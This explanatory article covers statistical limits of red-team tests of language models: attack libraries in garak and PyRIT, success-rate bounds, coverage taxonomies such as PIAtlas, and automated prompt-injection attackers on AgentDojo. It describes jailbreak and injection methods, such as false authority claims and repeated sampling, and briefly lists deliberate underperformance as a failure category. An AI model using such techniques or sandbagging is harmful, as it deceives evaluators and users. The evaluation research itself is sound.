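# Sampling from attack libraries: what a passed red-team test of an AI model shows

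## What is an attack library, and how do automated red teams draw from it?

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system under controlled conditions to find its weaknesses before a hostile person does. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI assistants, a red team writes inputs meant to make the model misbehave and records whether it does. At first people wrote these inputs by hand. Software now does much of this by building attacks from techniques that others have already discovered, sending the attacks to the model and scoring the replies. The stored collection of techniques is called an attack library. A model passes when no attack in the run succeeds, or when the share that succeed is below a limit the testers have set. How much a pass shows depends on which of the possible attacks the software tried and whether it would have detected a successful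 one.

### Attacks, and how testers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, such as a request for malware. A jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain is called universal, and an attacker who has one doesn't need to search for a new jailbreak for each request. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email, and the model follows them. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 120 papers, gives the examples of a model that sends sensitive information to an attacker's web address and a model that returns a false summary.

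Attacks also differ in whether they respond to the target. A static attack stays the same whatever the model replies. An adaptive attack changes in response to the replies, or to what the attacker knows about the model's defences, and a second language model often does the rewriting. Lin and colleagues treat both as searches through all possible texts for ones that make the model misbehave. People found the recognisable techniques, such as role-play or writing in cipher, by trial and error. Search programs produce far more prompts, though often with little diversity. Libraries hold both the named techniques and the search programs.

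The usual measure of the outcome is the attack success rate, or ASR. In the classical formula that Lin and colleagues give,

ASR = (I(Q₁) + I(Q₂) + … + I(Qₙ)) / n,

where Q₁ to Qₙ are the adversarial queries in the test set, and I is 1 if the model complied with the query and 0 if it did not. The formula leaves open who decides the value of I. Some researchers search the reply for stock phrases of refusal, while others ask a language model for a verdict. It also leaves open what counts as one item. Suppose testers attack ten harmful goals in five ways each, and five attacks succeed, each on a different goal. The ASR is 10% of attempts (5 of 50) and 50% of goals (5 of 10). Both figures are correct, so a reader needs the denominator before the percentage means anything.

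### Two tools and their libraries

garak is a free command-line scanner from the chip maker NVIDIA. The project page for version 0.18.0, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, lists more than 190 "probes" as of December 2026. A probe is a packaged test: a set of prompts, or a program that writes them, together with the failure it is trying to produce. NVIDIA groups the probes by kind of weakness, among them jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage and misinformation. Some therefore look for ordinary faults, such as invented facts, and involve no attacker at all.

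Outsiders can submit probes, but garak's *Writing a Probe* sets criteria for them. A new probe should differ from those already in the library, come with a research article or experiments showing that it works, and generate a reasonable number of prompts. These criteria exist partly because every added probe takes time and money to run.

Microsoft's PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, lets testers build attacks from separate parts. Version 1.0 came out on 24 July 2026 and version 1.1 on 4 September, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a review of the tool by the consultancy Rubinlake. Microsoft's *Attack Techniques*, which dates from shortly before version 1.0, defines a technique as anything that, once configured, generally helps an attack reach its objective, such as a role-play framing or a slow escalation over several turns. The page lists eleven techniques. The objective, the harmful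 thing the tester is trying to obtain, is separate and comes from a dataset. Testers can also add "converters", small programs that translate a prompt, encode it or turn it into an image. Microsoft designed them so that a user can stack several on one prompt.

An ordinary garak probe, by contrast, ties a technique to one target behaviour. NVIDIA has begun to separate the two with garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, which was still experimental in July 2026. With CAS, a tester can use one technique to target many behaviours, or many techniques to target one behaviour, and the report includes a matrix of techniques against behaviours.

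### One run, step by step

A run begins with harmful goals. PyRIT comes with ready-made test plans, and Microsoft's *Scenarios* describes ten of them as they stood in June 2026. One, a general check for harmful content, draws its goals from seven datasets: hate, fairness, violence, sexual content, harassment, misinformation and leakage. By default it takes up to four goals from each, for a maximum of 28.

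The tester then picks the techniques, either by name or by a tag such as "single turn". Ten are available in this plan. A tester who changes nothing gets only the two tagged "default", which are role-play and a method that primes the model with a long series of examples.

The software then combines techniques with goals. Two techniques and 28 goals make 56 attacks, and the plan adds 28 requests with no technique applied as a baseline. All ten techniques would make 280 attacks. Each attack is a variant, meaning one concrete input or conversation with all the details of wording, language and format filled in. Converters multiply the number again, because each can apply to any attack, alone or combined with others.

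The default settings already limit which attacks run, and testers can narrow the selection further. NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak* documents options for choosing probes by name, tag, tier of importance or target behaviour. By default, garak runs every probe marked active. This leaves out the inactive probes and all the "buffs", garak's counterpart to converters, which stay off unless the user asks for them. garak's default configuration also sets a soft limit of 256 prompts per probe. The resulting subset depends mostly on tags and defaults, and only slightly on chance. PyRIT does draw some goals at random. For example, one of its plans takes four random requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests.

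The software then queries the target. Language models give varying answers to the same input, so garak sends each prompt five times by default. A static attack ends once the target replies, while in an adaptive attack an attacker model reads each reply and writes the next message. One of PyRIT's plans also adapts, but by choosing which technique to try next on a goal. It usually picks one that has done well so far, occasionally picks one at random, and tries at most three per goal by default.

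A judge, which may be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether each attack succeeded. Garak's judges are called "detectors", and each looks for one kind of failure. A detector gives every reply a score from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a hit unless the user changes the threshold. According to garak's *FAQ*, most detectors use a classifier or look for keywords. PyRIT can use a language model to answer a question such as whether the target refused. Judges make mistakes, and when one misses a successful attack, the results show that the target resisted it.

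Finally, garak prints a report with the number of acceptable replies, the total and a failure rate for each probe and detector. In the FAQ, the maintainers answer "No" to whether the results have scientific validity, because scores from different probes do not share a scale. garak can also condense a run into a single summary score, but garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* calls it a security risk to rely on that score in place of the full report.

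A sample report in Microsoft's *Common Scenario Parameters* shows why readers need the full report. The summary gives an overall success rate of 0%, but the breakdown lists only two results, both from the baseline, where harmful requests were sent without any attack technique.

The choice of attacks increasingly depends on an AI agent's judgement, though the steps remain the same. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (May 2026) describes a person stating a goal in plain language and the agent picking the techniques, combining them, running them and writing up the findings. The article says agents are used this way because the catalogue of techniques and transformations has grown too fast for any operator to navigate fluently.

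### Why nobody runs everything

Suppose a library has 20 techniques, and a tester can switch each one on or off independently of the rest. The number of combinations is 2 multiplied by itself 20 times:

2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

One of these combinations is the plain request, with everything off. The other million or so are attacks that pursue a single harmful goal. Covering fifty goals takes about 52 million prompts, and sending each prompt five times takes about 262 million requests. A default garak run can take 80,000 requests or more, and garak's maintainers warn that sending requests one at a time often takes days and sometimes weeks. The full set would equal about 3,300 runs of that size.

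Treating each technique as either on or off is a conservative assumption. If each of the 20 techniques came in three versions, each would have four settings, including "off", and there would be 4²⁰ combinations per goal, or about 1.1 trillion. Microsoft mentions converters that rephrase one prompt in a hundred ways.

Combining at most three techniques at once greatly reduces the number of combinations to test. There are 20 singles, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, or 1,350 in all. Testing each one five times for each of 50 goals takes 337,500 requests, or about four default garak runs, which a well-funded team could manage. But the team would have no results for combinations of four or more techniques. A million combinations also would not be a million different attacks, since many would be garbled and many others would be near-copies of each other.

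### Three populations

The sentence "the model passed" can refer to three very different sets of attacks.

The smallest is the set of variants that the software ran. For this set, a pass is a record of what happened, but the record may be incomplete. The judge may have missed a success, or a variant that sometimes works may have failed by chance. A variant that works 5% of the time will fail five times in a row with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The garak maintainers advise at least two tries per prompt because a single try can miss behaviour that appears only occasionally.

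The set of all variants that the library can generate is much larger than the sample, and it includes every combination that the tester left out. A result for the sample may carry over to this set, but how far is a statistical question that depends on how the tester chose the sample. It also matters whether the set is a fixed list. *Scan With Your Own Dataset*, a page in the documentation for another scanner, Giskard, distinguishes generators that replay a written corpus from generators that use a language model to write new attacks during the scan. Replaying a corpus with the same random seed gives the same test every time, so a team can use it to check whether an update has weakened its model. Newly written attacks differ from run to run, so a second run adds evidence about attacks that the first did not contain.

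Then there are all the attacks that an adversary might use. These include techniques published too recently to be in any library, techniques that nobody has published, and attacks by a person who has studied this particular model's defences. Libraries lag behind by design. The garak maintainers want proof that a technique works before they accept it, so they leave out attacks that nobody has demonstrated. Microsoft invites contributors to fill a known gap in PyRIT, telling them that research papers describe hundreds of attacks and that PyRIT could capture many of them. No list of this population exists, so nobody can draw a random sample from it.

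A successful attack proves more than a pass does. One success proves that the model has a weakness, however many other attacks failed, and a person can confirm it by reading the transcript. It doesn't show how common the weakness is or how much harm it could do. To prove that a model has no weakness, a run would have to include every attack in the population. Giskard warns its users: "A scan that finds nothing does not mean your agent is safe." Such a result shows only that the scenarios in that scan did not break the agent. A pass should still raise a tester's confidence, because a model with poor defences would probably have failed a large and varied set of attacks. How much it should do so depends on what was in the set.

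## What does a pass show about the part of the library that was not run?

When a tester draws attacks at random from a library and all of them fail, the result limits how many of the untried attacks are likely to work. The limit depends mainly on the number of draws and applies only to that library.

### A library of 200 techniques

Suppose a library lists 200 techniques, a tester draws 40 at random, and all 40 fail. A technique is "working" if it would succeed when run the same way the tester ran those 40. Assume for now that the judge catches every success.

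If exactly one technique in the library works, the tester had 40 chances in 200 of drawing it. The test therefore misses it with probability 160/200, or 80%. If two techniques work, the chance of missing both is (160/200) × (159/199), or 64%. With M working techniques, the chance of a clean result is

P(no successes) = C(200 − M, 40) / C(200, 40),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. It describes draws from a finite collection when nothing goes back in between draws.

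The formula takes M as given, but M is what the tester wants to know. The standard solution is to try every possible value of M and discard those that would make the observed result too unlikely. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang use this approach, known as inverting tests, in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (2021) to find exact limits on the number of "special items" in a population. Here, a clean result would occur 32% of the time with five working techniques, 10% with ten, 6.3% with twelve and just under 5% with thirteen. A tester who discards every value of M that would give a clean result 5% of the time or less is left with 0 to 12. At 95% confidence, then, as many as 12 of the 160 untried techniques may work.

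The 95% means that if testers applied this method to many libraries, the limit would be correct at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular library holds 12 or fewer working techniques, because that probability would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

Larger samples lower the limit, but slowly:

| Techniques drawn from 200, all failing | Chance of missing a single working technique | Most working techniques that may remain, at 95% confidence |
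|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 12 |
| 100 | 50% | 4 |
| 150 | 25% | 2 |
| 190 | 5% | 0 |

To exclude even one working technique at this level of confidence, the tester has to run 95% of the library.

Vets do the same calculation when they test part of a shipment of live animals for disease, or when a country wants to regain disease-free status after an outbreak. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) lists formulas for it, all of which allow for a test that misses some infected animals. A red team whose judge misses some successful attacks needs the same correction, which raises the limit.

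### A pool too large to list

A library that combines techniques can generate millions of variants. In a pool that large, removing one variant hardly changes the rest, so every draw has practically the same chance p of succeeding. The chance that n independent draws all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

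p ≈ 3/n.

If 1,000 attacks are drawn at random from the library and none succeeds, the rule of three (3/n for n draws) gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the share of attacks in the library that would succeed, at 95% confidence. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and the difference matters only for small samples. For 40 draws, the exact limit is 7.2% and the rule of three gives 7.5%.

The formula does not include the size of the pool, so a thousand random draws support the same limit whether the pool holds a million variants or a billion. For the library of 200, the finite calculation, which takes size into account, lowered the limit slightly, from 14 techniques (7.2% of 200) to 12.

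Some testers define a pass as a success rate below a stated share, so they need a limit that also works when a few attacks succeed. The Clopper-Pearson method provides one. For x successes in n draws, the upper limit is the value of p that solves

C(n, 0) p⁰(1 − p)ⁿ + C(n, 1) p¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n, x) pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ = 0.05.

The left side is the probability of seeing x successes or fewer. When x is 0, only the first term remains, which gives the equation behind the rule of three. Suppose a model passes if at most 1% of draws succeed, and 10 of 1,000 do. The upper limit is then about 1.7%, so the true rate could be well above 1% even though the model passed.

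Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give the two-sided version, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. For zero successes, its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). At 1,000 draws this is 0.37%, compared with 0.30% for the one-sided version. Both are valid 95% limits, and a report should state which one it uses.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the one-sided version to public benchmarks. If a model produces no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench collection, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%. Kaur also calculates how often a model with a known failure rate would produce no harmful outputs on 520 prompts. This would happen in 0.5% of runs for a model that fails 1% of the time, in 59% of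 runs at a failure rate of 0.1%, and in 95% at 0.01%.

A test with no failures is therefore strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model, one with half the failure rate of the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a run of 520 prompts with no failures multiplies the odds of the lower rate by nearly 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies them by only 1.3.

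### An attacker who keeps drawing

A limit of 0.3% is a rate per draw, and attackers can draw many times. If the true rate is 0.3%, the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 1,000 draws from the same pool is

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This is because the limit was chosen as the success rate at which 1,000 draws would all fail only 5% of the time. In a test of any size, if all n draws fail, the tester still can't exclude a success rate that would give an attacker with n draws a 95% chance of at least one success.

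For that attacker to have at most a 5% chance of at least one success in 1,000 draws, the success rate per draw would have to be about 0.005% or lower. To establish this at 95% confidence, a tester would need about 58,000 draws without a success.

The 0.3% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero. If someone began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after 1,000 failed attacks they should put the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 draws at about 50%. Someone who already had good reason to think the defences were strong would arrive at a lower figure.

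An attacker's results also depend on whether some harmful requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose two models each have an average success rate of 1% per attempt, and an attacker makes 100 attempts at each request. On the first model, every request has the same 1% chance per attempt, so the attacker succeeds on about 63% of them. On the second, one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, so the attacker succeeds on 1% of them, however many attempts they make.

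Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured this effect. They write ASR@N for the share of harmful requests that an attacker obtains within N attempts each. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The researchers assume that success chances vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit its shape to a small test. From a test with n attempts per request, they predict

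ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α,

where α comes from the fit and controls how fast success grows. With 100 attempts per request, their predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, against 12 for a simpler method.

However, this method can estimate how quickly further successes will follow only if some attempts have already succeeded. If none have, as in a perfect pass, the best-fitting α approaches 0, and the formula predicts no success for any number of attempts.

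### Random, stratified and targeted draws

All these limits depend on choosing the techniques at random. If the tester with 200 techniques runs only the 40 oldest, and the developer has trained the model to resist exactly those, the model would pass every time, even if the other 160 all worked. Kaur makes the general point that finding zero harms on one distribution of inputs places no upper limit on the rate of harm on another, unless some further assumption links the two.

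The limit of 12 would not apply to a default run of garak or PyRIT, even one that covered 40 techniques out of 200, because these tools select techniques by tag rather than at random. PyRIT does draw four HarmBench requests at random, but that supports only a weak limit, because a technique that fails on all four could still work on roughly half of the benchmark.

"At random" is also incomplete unless the tester says what has an equal chance of selection. Twenty techniques that can each be on or off allow about a million combinations. If every combination is equally likely to be drawn, the average draw uses ten techniques, and only about one draw in 1,000 uses three or fewer. A test of 1,000 such draws would give the tester a valid upper limit on the share of all combinations that succeed, but almost no evidence about simple attacks, which many attackers would try first.

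Stratified sampling solves this problem. The tester divides the library into groups, called strata, and draws at random from each. Attacks could be grouped by the number of techniques they combine or by attack family, a group of techniques that work in a similar way. According to Stevenson, this gives a more precise estimate than a simple random sample when outcomes vary much less within strata than between them.

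Suppose the 200 techniques fall into ten families of 20. A simple random sample of 40 has about a 9% chance of leaving out at least one family. A stratified sample, with four techniques drawn from each family, removes that risk. If all members of a family succeed or fail together, the stratified sample is certain to find any family that works, and one technique from each family would be enough.

If members of a family behave differently, stratification helps much less. The test still misses a single working technique 80% of the time, because the tester draws only four of the 20 in its family. When all four fail, as many as nine of the 20 may work, at 95% confidence. The limit for one family is always looser than the limit for the library, because it rests on fewer draws. The same thing happens in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes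 specialists applying the rule of three separately to age and gender groups. If a red team draws 100 techniques from each of ten large families and all 1,000 fail, the limit is 0.3% for the average across the families but 3% for each family.

If the families differ in size and the tester draws the same number of techniques from each, the tester also needs to weight the results by family size. A plain average would give a family of five techniques as much influence as a family of fifty.

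Some testers would rather run the attacks most likely to work. Stevenson describes a similar method in animal health, risk-based sampling, which concentrates tests on high-risk groups. It can detect a problem with fewer tests, but the calculation requires an estimate of how much greater the risk is in each group. A red team would have to estimate in advance which techniques are strongest against this model and by how much, and an error in that estimate would make the limit wrong.

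### What counts as one draw

The n in these formulas can refer to techniques, variants, requests or responses, and the choice can change the answer by a factor of a hundred. Imagine that the tester draws 40 of the 200 techniques at random and tries each on the same 25 requests, also drawn at random from a large collection. That makes 1,000 variants. The tester samples five responses to each, and none of the 5,000 responses is harmful. The run supports several different limits:

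| Question | Number of draws | Upper limit, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| How often would these same 1,000 variants succeed if sent again, on average? | 5,000 responses | 0.06% |
| How often would one particular variant succeed if sent again? | 5 responses | 45% |
| On what share of other requests would any of these 40 techniques succeed? | 25 requests | 11% |
| What share of the library's techniques would succeed on any of these 25 requests? | 40 techniques | 6% (12 of 200) |

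Sending more copies of each attack would lower the first two limits but not the others. The 0.06% figure is correct for the attacks that ran, but quoting it as a limit on the untried techniques understates that limit by a factor of 100. Draws that are near-copies of one another also provide less evidence than the same number of distinct draws.

Kaur found a real case of this ambiguity in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reports that on 4 of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users encounter.

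In adaptive testing the unit is larger still. Kaur counts a hundred messages from an expert as one trial if each message is based on the reply to the last, because the messages are not independent. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and keeping nothing from the first. Even one adaptive trial can still be informative. Kaur gives a hypothetical campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If that campaign fails to break a model once, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. If unsafe models failed on 0.1% of a fixed benchmark's prompts and acceptable models on 0.05%, a model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence. If a campaign broke both kinds of model equally often, its failure to break a model would provide no evidence either way. To weigh a failed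 campaign, a tester needs to know how often the same procedure breaks a model known to be unsafe.

The model's settings belong in the description too. Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to one fixed prompt at two values of temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A limit calculated from the responses at 0.7 would not reliably apply at 1.0.

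### Averages and the worst case

The success share is an average over the pool, so even a low limit on it can allow many working variants. In a pool of a million variants, a success share of 0.3% means 3,000 that work. An attacker needs to find only one, and can then reuse it or pass it on. The average also gives every success equal weight, whether the variant obtains one mildly harmful answer or is a universal jailbreak.

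Results can differ greatly from one prompt to another. *Lumos (2025)*, a study on certifying language-model systems, tests each of ten prompts with 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks and calculates bounds on the probability of a safe response. For one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the probability was at least 79% on three of the prompts and at most 21% on three others. The average over all ten was between 52% and 76%, too low for the first three prompts and too high for the other three.

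To put an upper limit on the success rate of the worst variant, a tester needs enough responses to each variant separately. Showing at 95% confidence that one variant succeeds less than 1% of the time takes about 300 responses to it with no successes. For 1,000 variants, that comes to 300,000 responses, and the limit still covers only the variants the tester ran.

### When a success rate supports a wider claim

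*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an ASR as an estimate of a probability in some wider population, just as a survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the survival rate among future patients. Researchers have to define that probability before they can say how well the ASR estimates it. The definition has to cover what counts as success, which harmful goals are of interest and how often each comes up, and the attack conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information.

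Chouldechova and colleagues then set two conditions for comparing ASRs between models or attack methods. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the probabilities the two ASRs estimate must be worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR must accurately measure the probability it is supposed to estimate. A large sample reduces random error, but it can't fix a failure of either condition.

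The main example is a published comparison of two attack methods on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. Varying the model's output settings had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89%, while using a search program to add text to the prompt had an ASR of 31%. But the first figure came from 392 responses per request, eight at each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the attack counted as a success if the judge found that response harmful. The second figure came from a single response per request. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on one attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. Because the two figures measure different things, the gap between them does not show which method is better.

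Passes have the same problem. A result of no successes on 100 requests shows much less after one attempt at each than after 392 attempts at each. *EvalSafetyGap (2026)*, a survey of problems in model evaluation, similarly says that the number of attempts and the stopping rule determine whether a score describes single attempts or accumulated ones.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with no attack technique and at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the earlier study that supplied the requests, a single attempt at each succeeded for 31%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a model that refuses most requests on a single attempt can still comply with most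 of them at least once when each is repeated many times.

The same requests show a failure of measurement validity. The earlier study listed ten of them as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten against the policy and found that complying would clearly break it in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. If a model complies with a borderline or acceptable request, the test counts a successful attack even though little or no harm was done. A refusal counts towards a pass but shows very little about whether the model would refuse a request that really broke the policy.

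## What do coverage percentages count?

Many red teams report coverage as well as an attack success rate, with claims such as "we tested 90% of known techniques." To calculate that percentage, someone first has to divide all possible attacks into a list of countable items, called a taxonomy, and decide what counts as covering one. The number of items in the taxonomy is the denominator, so two teams can run the same attacks and report very different percentages because they used different taxonomies.

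### Four ways to sort one attack

Suppose an attacker wants an AI email assistant to forward confidential meeting notes to an outside address. The attacker sends an email with an instruction falsely attributed to the user's manager, after using a language model to refine the wording over many tries. A taxonomy can sort this attack by its delivery channel (email), its goal (data theft), its construction (a false claim of authority) or its search method (automated rewriting). Any of the four can change while the others stay the same. The attacker could put the same false claim in a shared document, or use it to obtain a password.

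Coverage percentages can mislead when one list mixes these axes. Suppose a checklist has four items: email injection, data theft, false authority and machine-written attacks. The single attack above ticks all four, so the tester can report 100% coverage after one attempt. If the checklist also had boxes for web pages, calendars and shared documents, a tester could tick them by repeating the same false claim in each, without ever trying a new construction. Separate lists of, say, five channels, four goals and six constructions would give 120 combinations, and the attack would cover one of them.

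### A taxonomy with a single axis

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, compared 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes, which contain 1,488 categories in total. They found that 779 of the categories concern how an attack is constructed and the other 709 do not. Most of the schemes sort attacks by something other than construction or mix several criteria. Those that do list constructions divide them differently. One has 29 techniques and another has five, so a team that "covered every technique" might have covered either number, depending on the scheme it used.

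In October 2026 the two researchers published their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, which sorts prompt injections only by how they are constructed, not by how they are delivered, what their goal is or how the attacker found them. It excludes jailbreaks in which the attacker has no trusted instructions to override, so a PIAtlas percentage doesn't measure coverage of those.

To derive the classes, Damianakis and Psounis held the attacker's request fixed and asked what else in the text could change. They describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions, weighs the reasons to comply, judges the request in its situation and chooses a form of reply. This is a simplified account of behaviour and not a description of how the software works inside. Each decision gives an attacker one thing to change, and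 each of these became a class:

| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 7 | 26 |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source of the text | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | How easily a checker can read the text | 8 | 28 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 7 | 32 |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role in which the model acts | 4 | 13 |
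| Output coercion | The form of the reply | 3 | 18 |
| Total | | 34 | 131 |

A technique is one way of making the change, such as falsely claiming authority, which is a kind of social engineering. A sub-technique is a recognisable form the technique takes in real text.

None of the 1,488 older categories required a seventh class, but Damianakis and Psounis call six an approximation and say that merging social engineering with scenario framing would also make sense. That choice can change a coverage figure even when the attacks stay the same. A test that uses every class except scenario framing covers five of six classes, or 83%, but would cover five of five, or 100%, after the merger.

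Like an attack library, the list contains only what people have documented, and a new class must appear in at least three independent sources or incidents to be added. If researchers later expanded the list from 34 techniques to 50, the coverage of a test that had included 31 of them would drop from 91% to 62%.

Sorting by one axis makes the count clearer but hides the other axes. When Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026, none needed more than three classes. Many of the attacks were simple in construction and succeeded because of how they were delivered, for instance in planted text that human reviewers could not see. A tester could cover all 34 techniques through one channel and still miss such an attack.

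### Lists made for other purposes

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, covers attacks on AI systems in general. Damianakis and Psounis describe its main axis as tactics (what an attacker is trying to achieve at each stage) crossed with techniques for achieving them. Its categories also draw on delivery, search method and the stage of the attack. Its case studies include a theft of data through Slack's AI assistant. Having several axes in one place helps a security team use the catalogue to trace an incident from start to finish.

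The Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks security risks. It comes from the GenAI Security Project, which OWASP (2026) describes as a global open-source community. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for its lists of security risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the current edition dates from 4 August 2026 and is meant to help developers and security staff set priorities. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the ten categories. Prompt injection is first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The others include supply chain risks, misinformation and unbounded consumption.

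Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* says that security teams nevertheless treat the ranking as a coverage checklist. All 34 PIAtlas techniques are ways of carrying out a prompt injection, so a team that tried all of them might cover only one of the ten categories. Another team could mark all ten as covered even if it had tried only one injection technique. The categories also overlap. If an injection makes an agent with too many permissions reveal private data, the incident belongs under prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure.

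Percentages based on kinds of failure have a similar limit. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports "full category coverage" for a search that found 47 vulnerabilities in the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The six categories are undesirable behaviours, such as leaking data or deliberately underperforming, and the search covered each by finding at least one example. Requiring the search to spread across categories clearly widened the range of failures, since without that requirement it found 44 vulnerabilities in only two categories. But the coverage figure doesn't count the attack techniques that the search tried.

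### One test, three percentages

Even within one taxonomy, the coverage percentage depends on the level at which the tester counts. Suppose one team runs six attacks, one from each PIAtlas class, and another runs 32, one for each sub-technique of social engineering. Assume each attack uses only one sub-technique.

| Test | Classes covered | Techniques covered | Sub-techniques covered |
|---|---|---|---|
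| One attack from each class | 6 of 6 (100%) | 6 of 34 (18%) | 6 of 131 (5%) |
| Every form of social engineering | 1 of 6 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 32 of 131 (24%) |

The six-attack test covers every class but very few sub-techniques, so which of the two tests looks more thorough depends on the level at which coverage is counted. As with the families in stratified sampling, one attack per class is enough only if all the attacks in a class succeed or fail together. Otherwise, the result doesn't show whether the other 125 sub-techniques would work.

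Real attacks usually combine techniques, which makes high coverage of classes even easier to reach. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks, and the median template used two classes and three techniques. Some used five classes, so a tester who chose carefully could cover all six with two attacks. If both attacks failed, the tester would know very little about how each technique performs alone.

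Counting techniques gives more detail than counting classes, but the labels contain more errors. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled these templates and 4,000 others from a competition. One of the researchers then labelled a sample of 300 without seeing the model's answers. The two agreed on the full set of classes for 87% of the sample, but on the full set of techniques for only 56%. Most disagreements were partial, and the overall match on techniques was still good. But when a report lists a single rare technique as covered by a test, that may be the result of a labelling mistake.

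### Techniques tried and techniques that worked

A coverage percentage can measure either attempt coverage, the share of listed techniques that the tester tried, or success coverage, the share that worked at least once.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026) report success coverage in *AUTOPI*. AutoPI, released in November 2026, is an automated attacker that works through PIAtlas item by item. Its version of the list has 132 sub-techniques because the researchers added one for a technique that had none. They tested AutoPI mainly on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office software. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved that goal.

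In each scenario, AutoPI first tries the benchmark's own injection. If that fails, a language model writes one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques, and AutoPI tries them in turn. If all of these fail, it writes up to three new versions of each, using a diagnosis of what went wrong. AutoPI can therefore make up to 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts per scenario, stopping at the first success.

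Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI and three other recent attackers against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. For each attacker, they counted the techniques present in the first successful injection of every scenario it broke:

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Classes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI | 43% | 6 of 6 | 31 of 34 (91%) | 78 of 132 (59%) |
| PIMiner | 65% | 6 of 6 | 22 of 34 (65%) | 48 of 132 (36%) |
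| Climbing the Hill | 87% | 6 of 6 | 21 of 34 (62%) | 38 of 132 (29%) |
| AutoDojo | 62%, on three of the four task suites | 5 of 6 | 21 of 34 (62%) | 38 of 132 (29%) |

At class level, three of the four attackers tie at 100%. Differences appear only at the finer levels, where higher success rates go with lower coverage. Climbing the Hill broke twice as many scenarios as AutoPI, but it relied on a few dependable techniques, and more than 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority. AutoPI's smaller number of successes may be more useful to a developer who wants varied examples for training a model.

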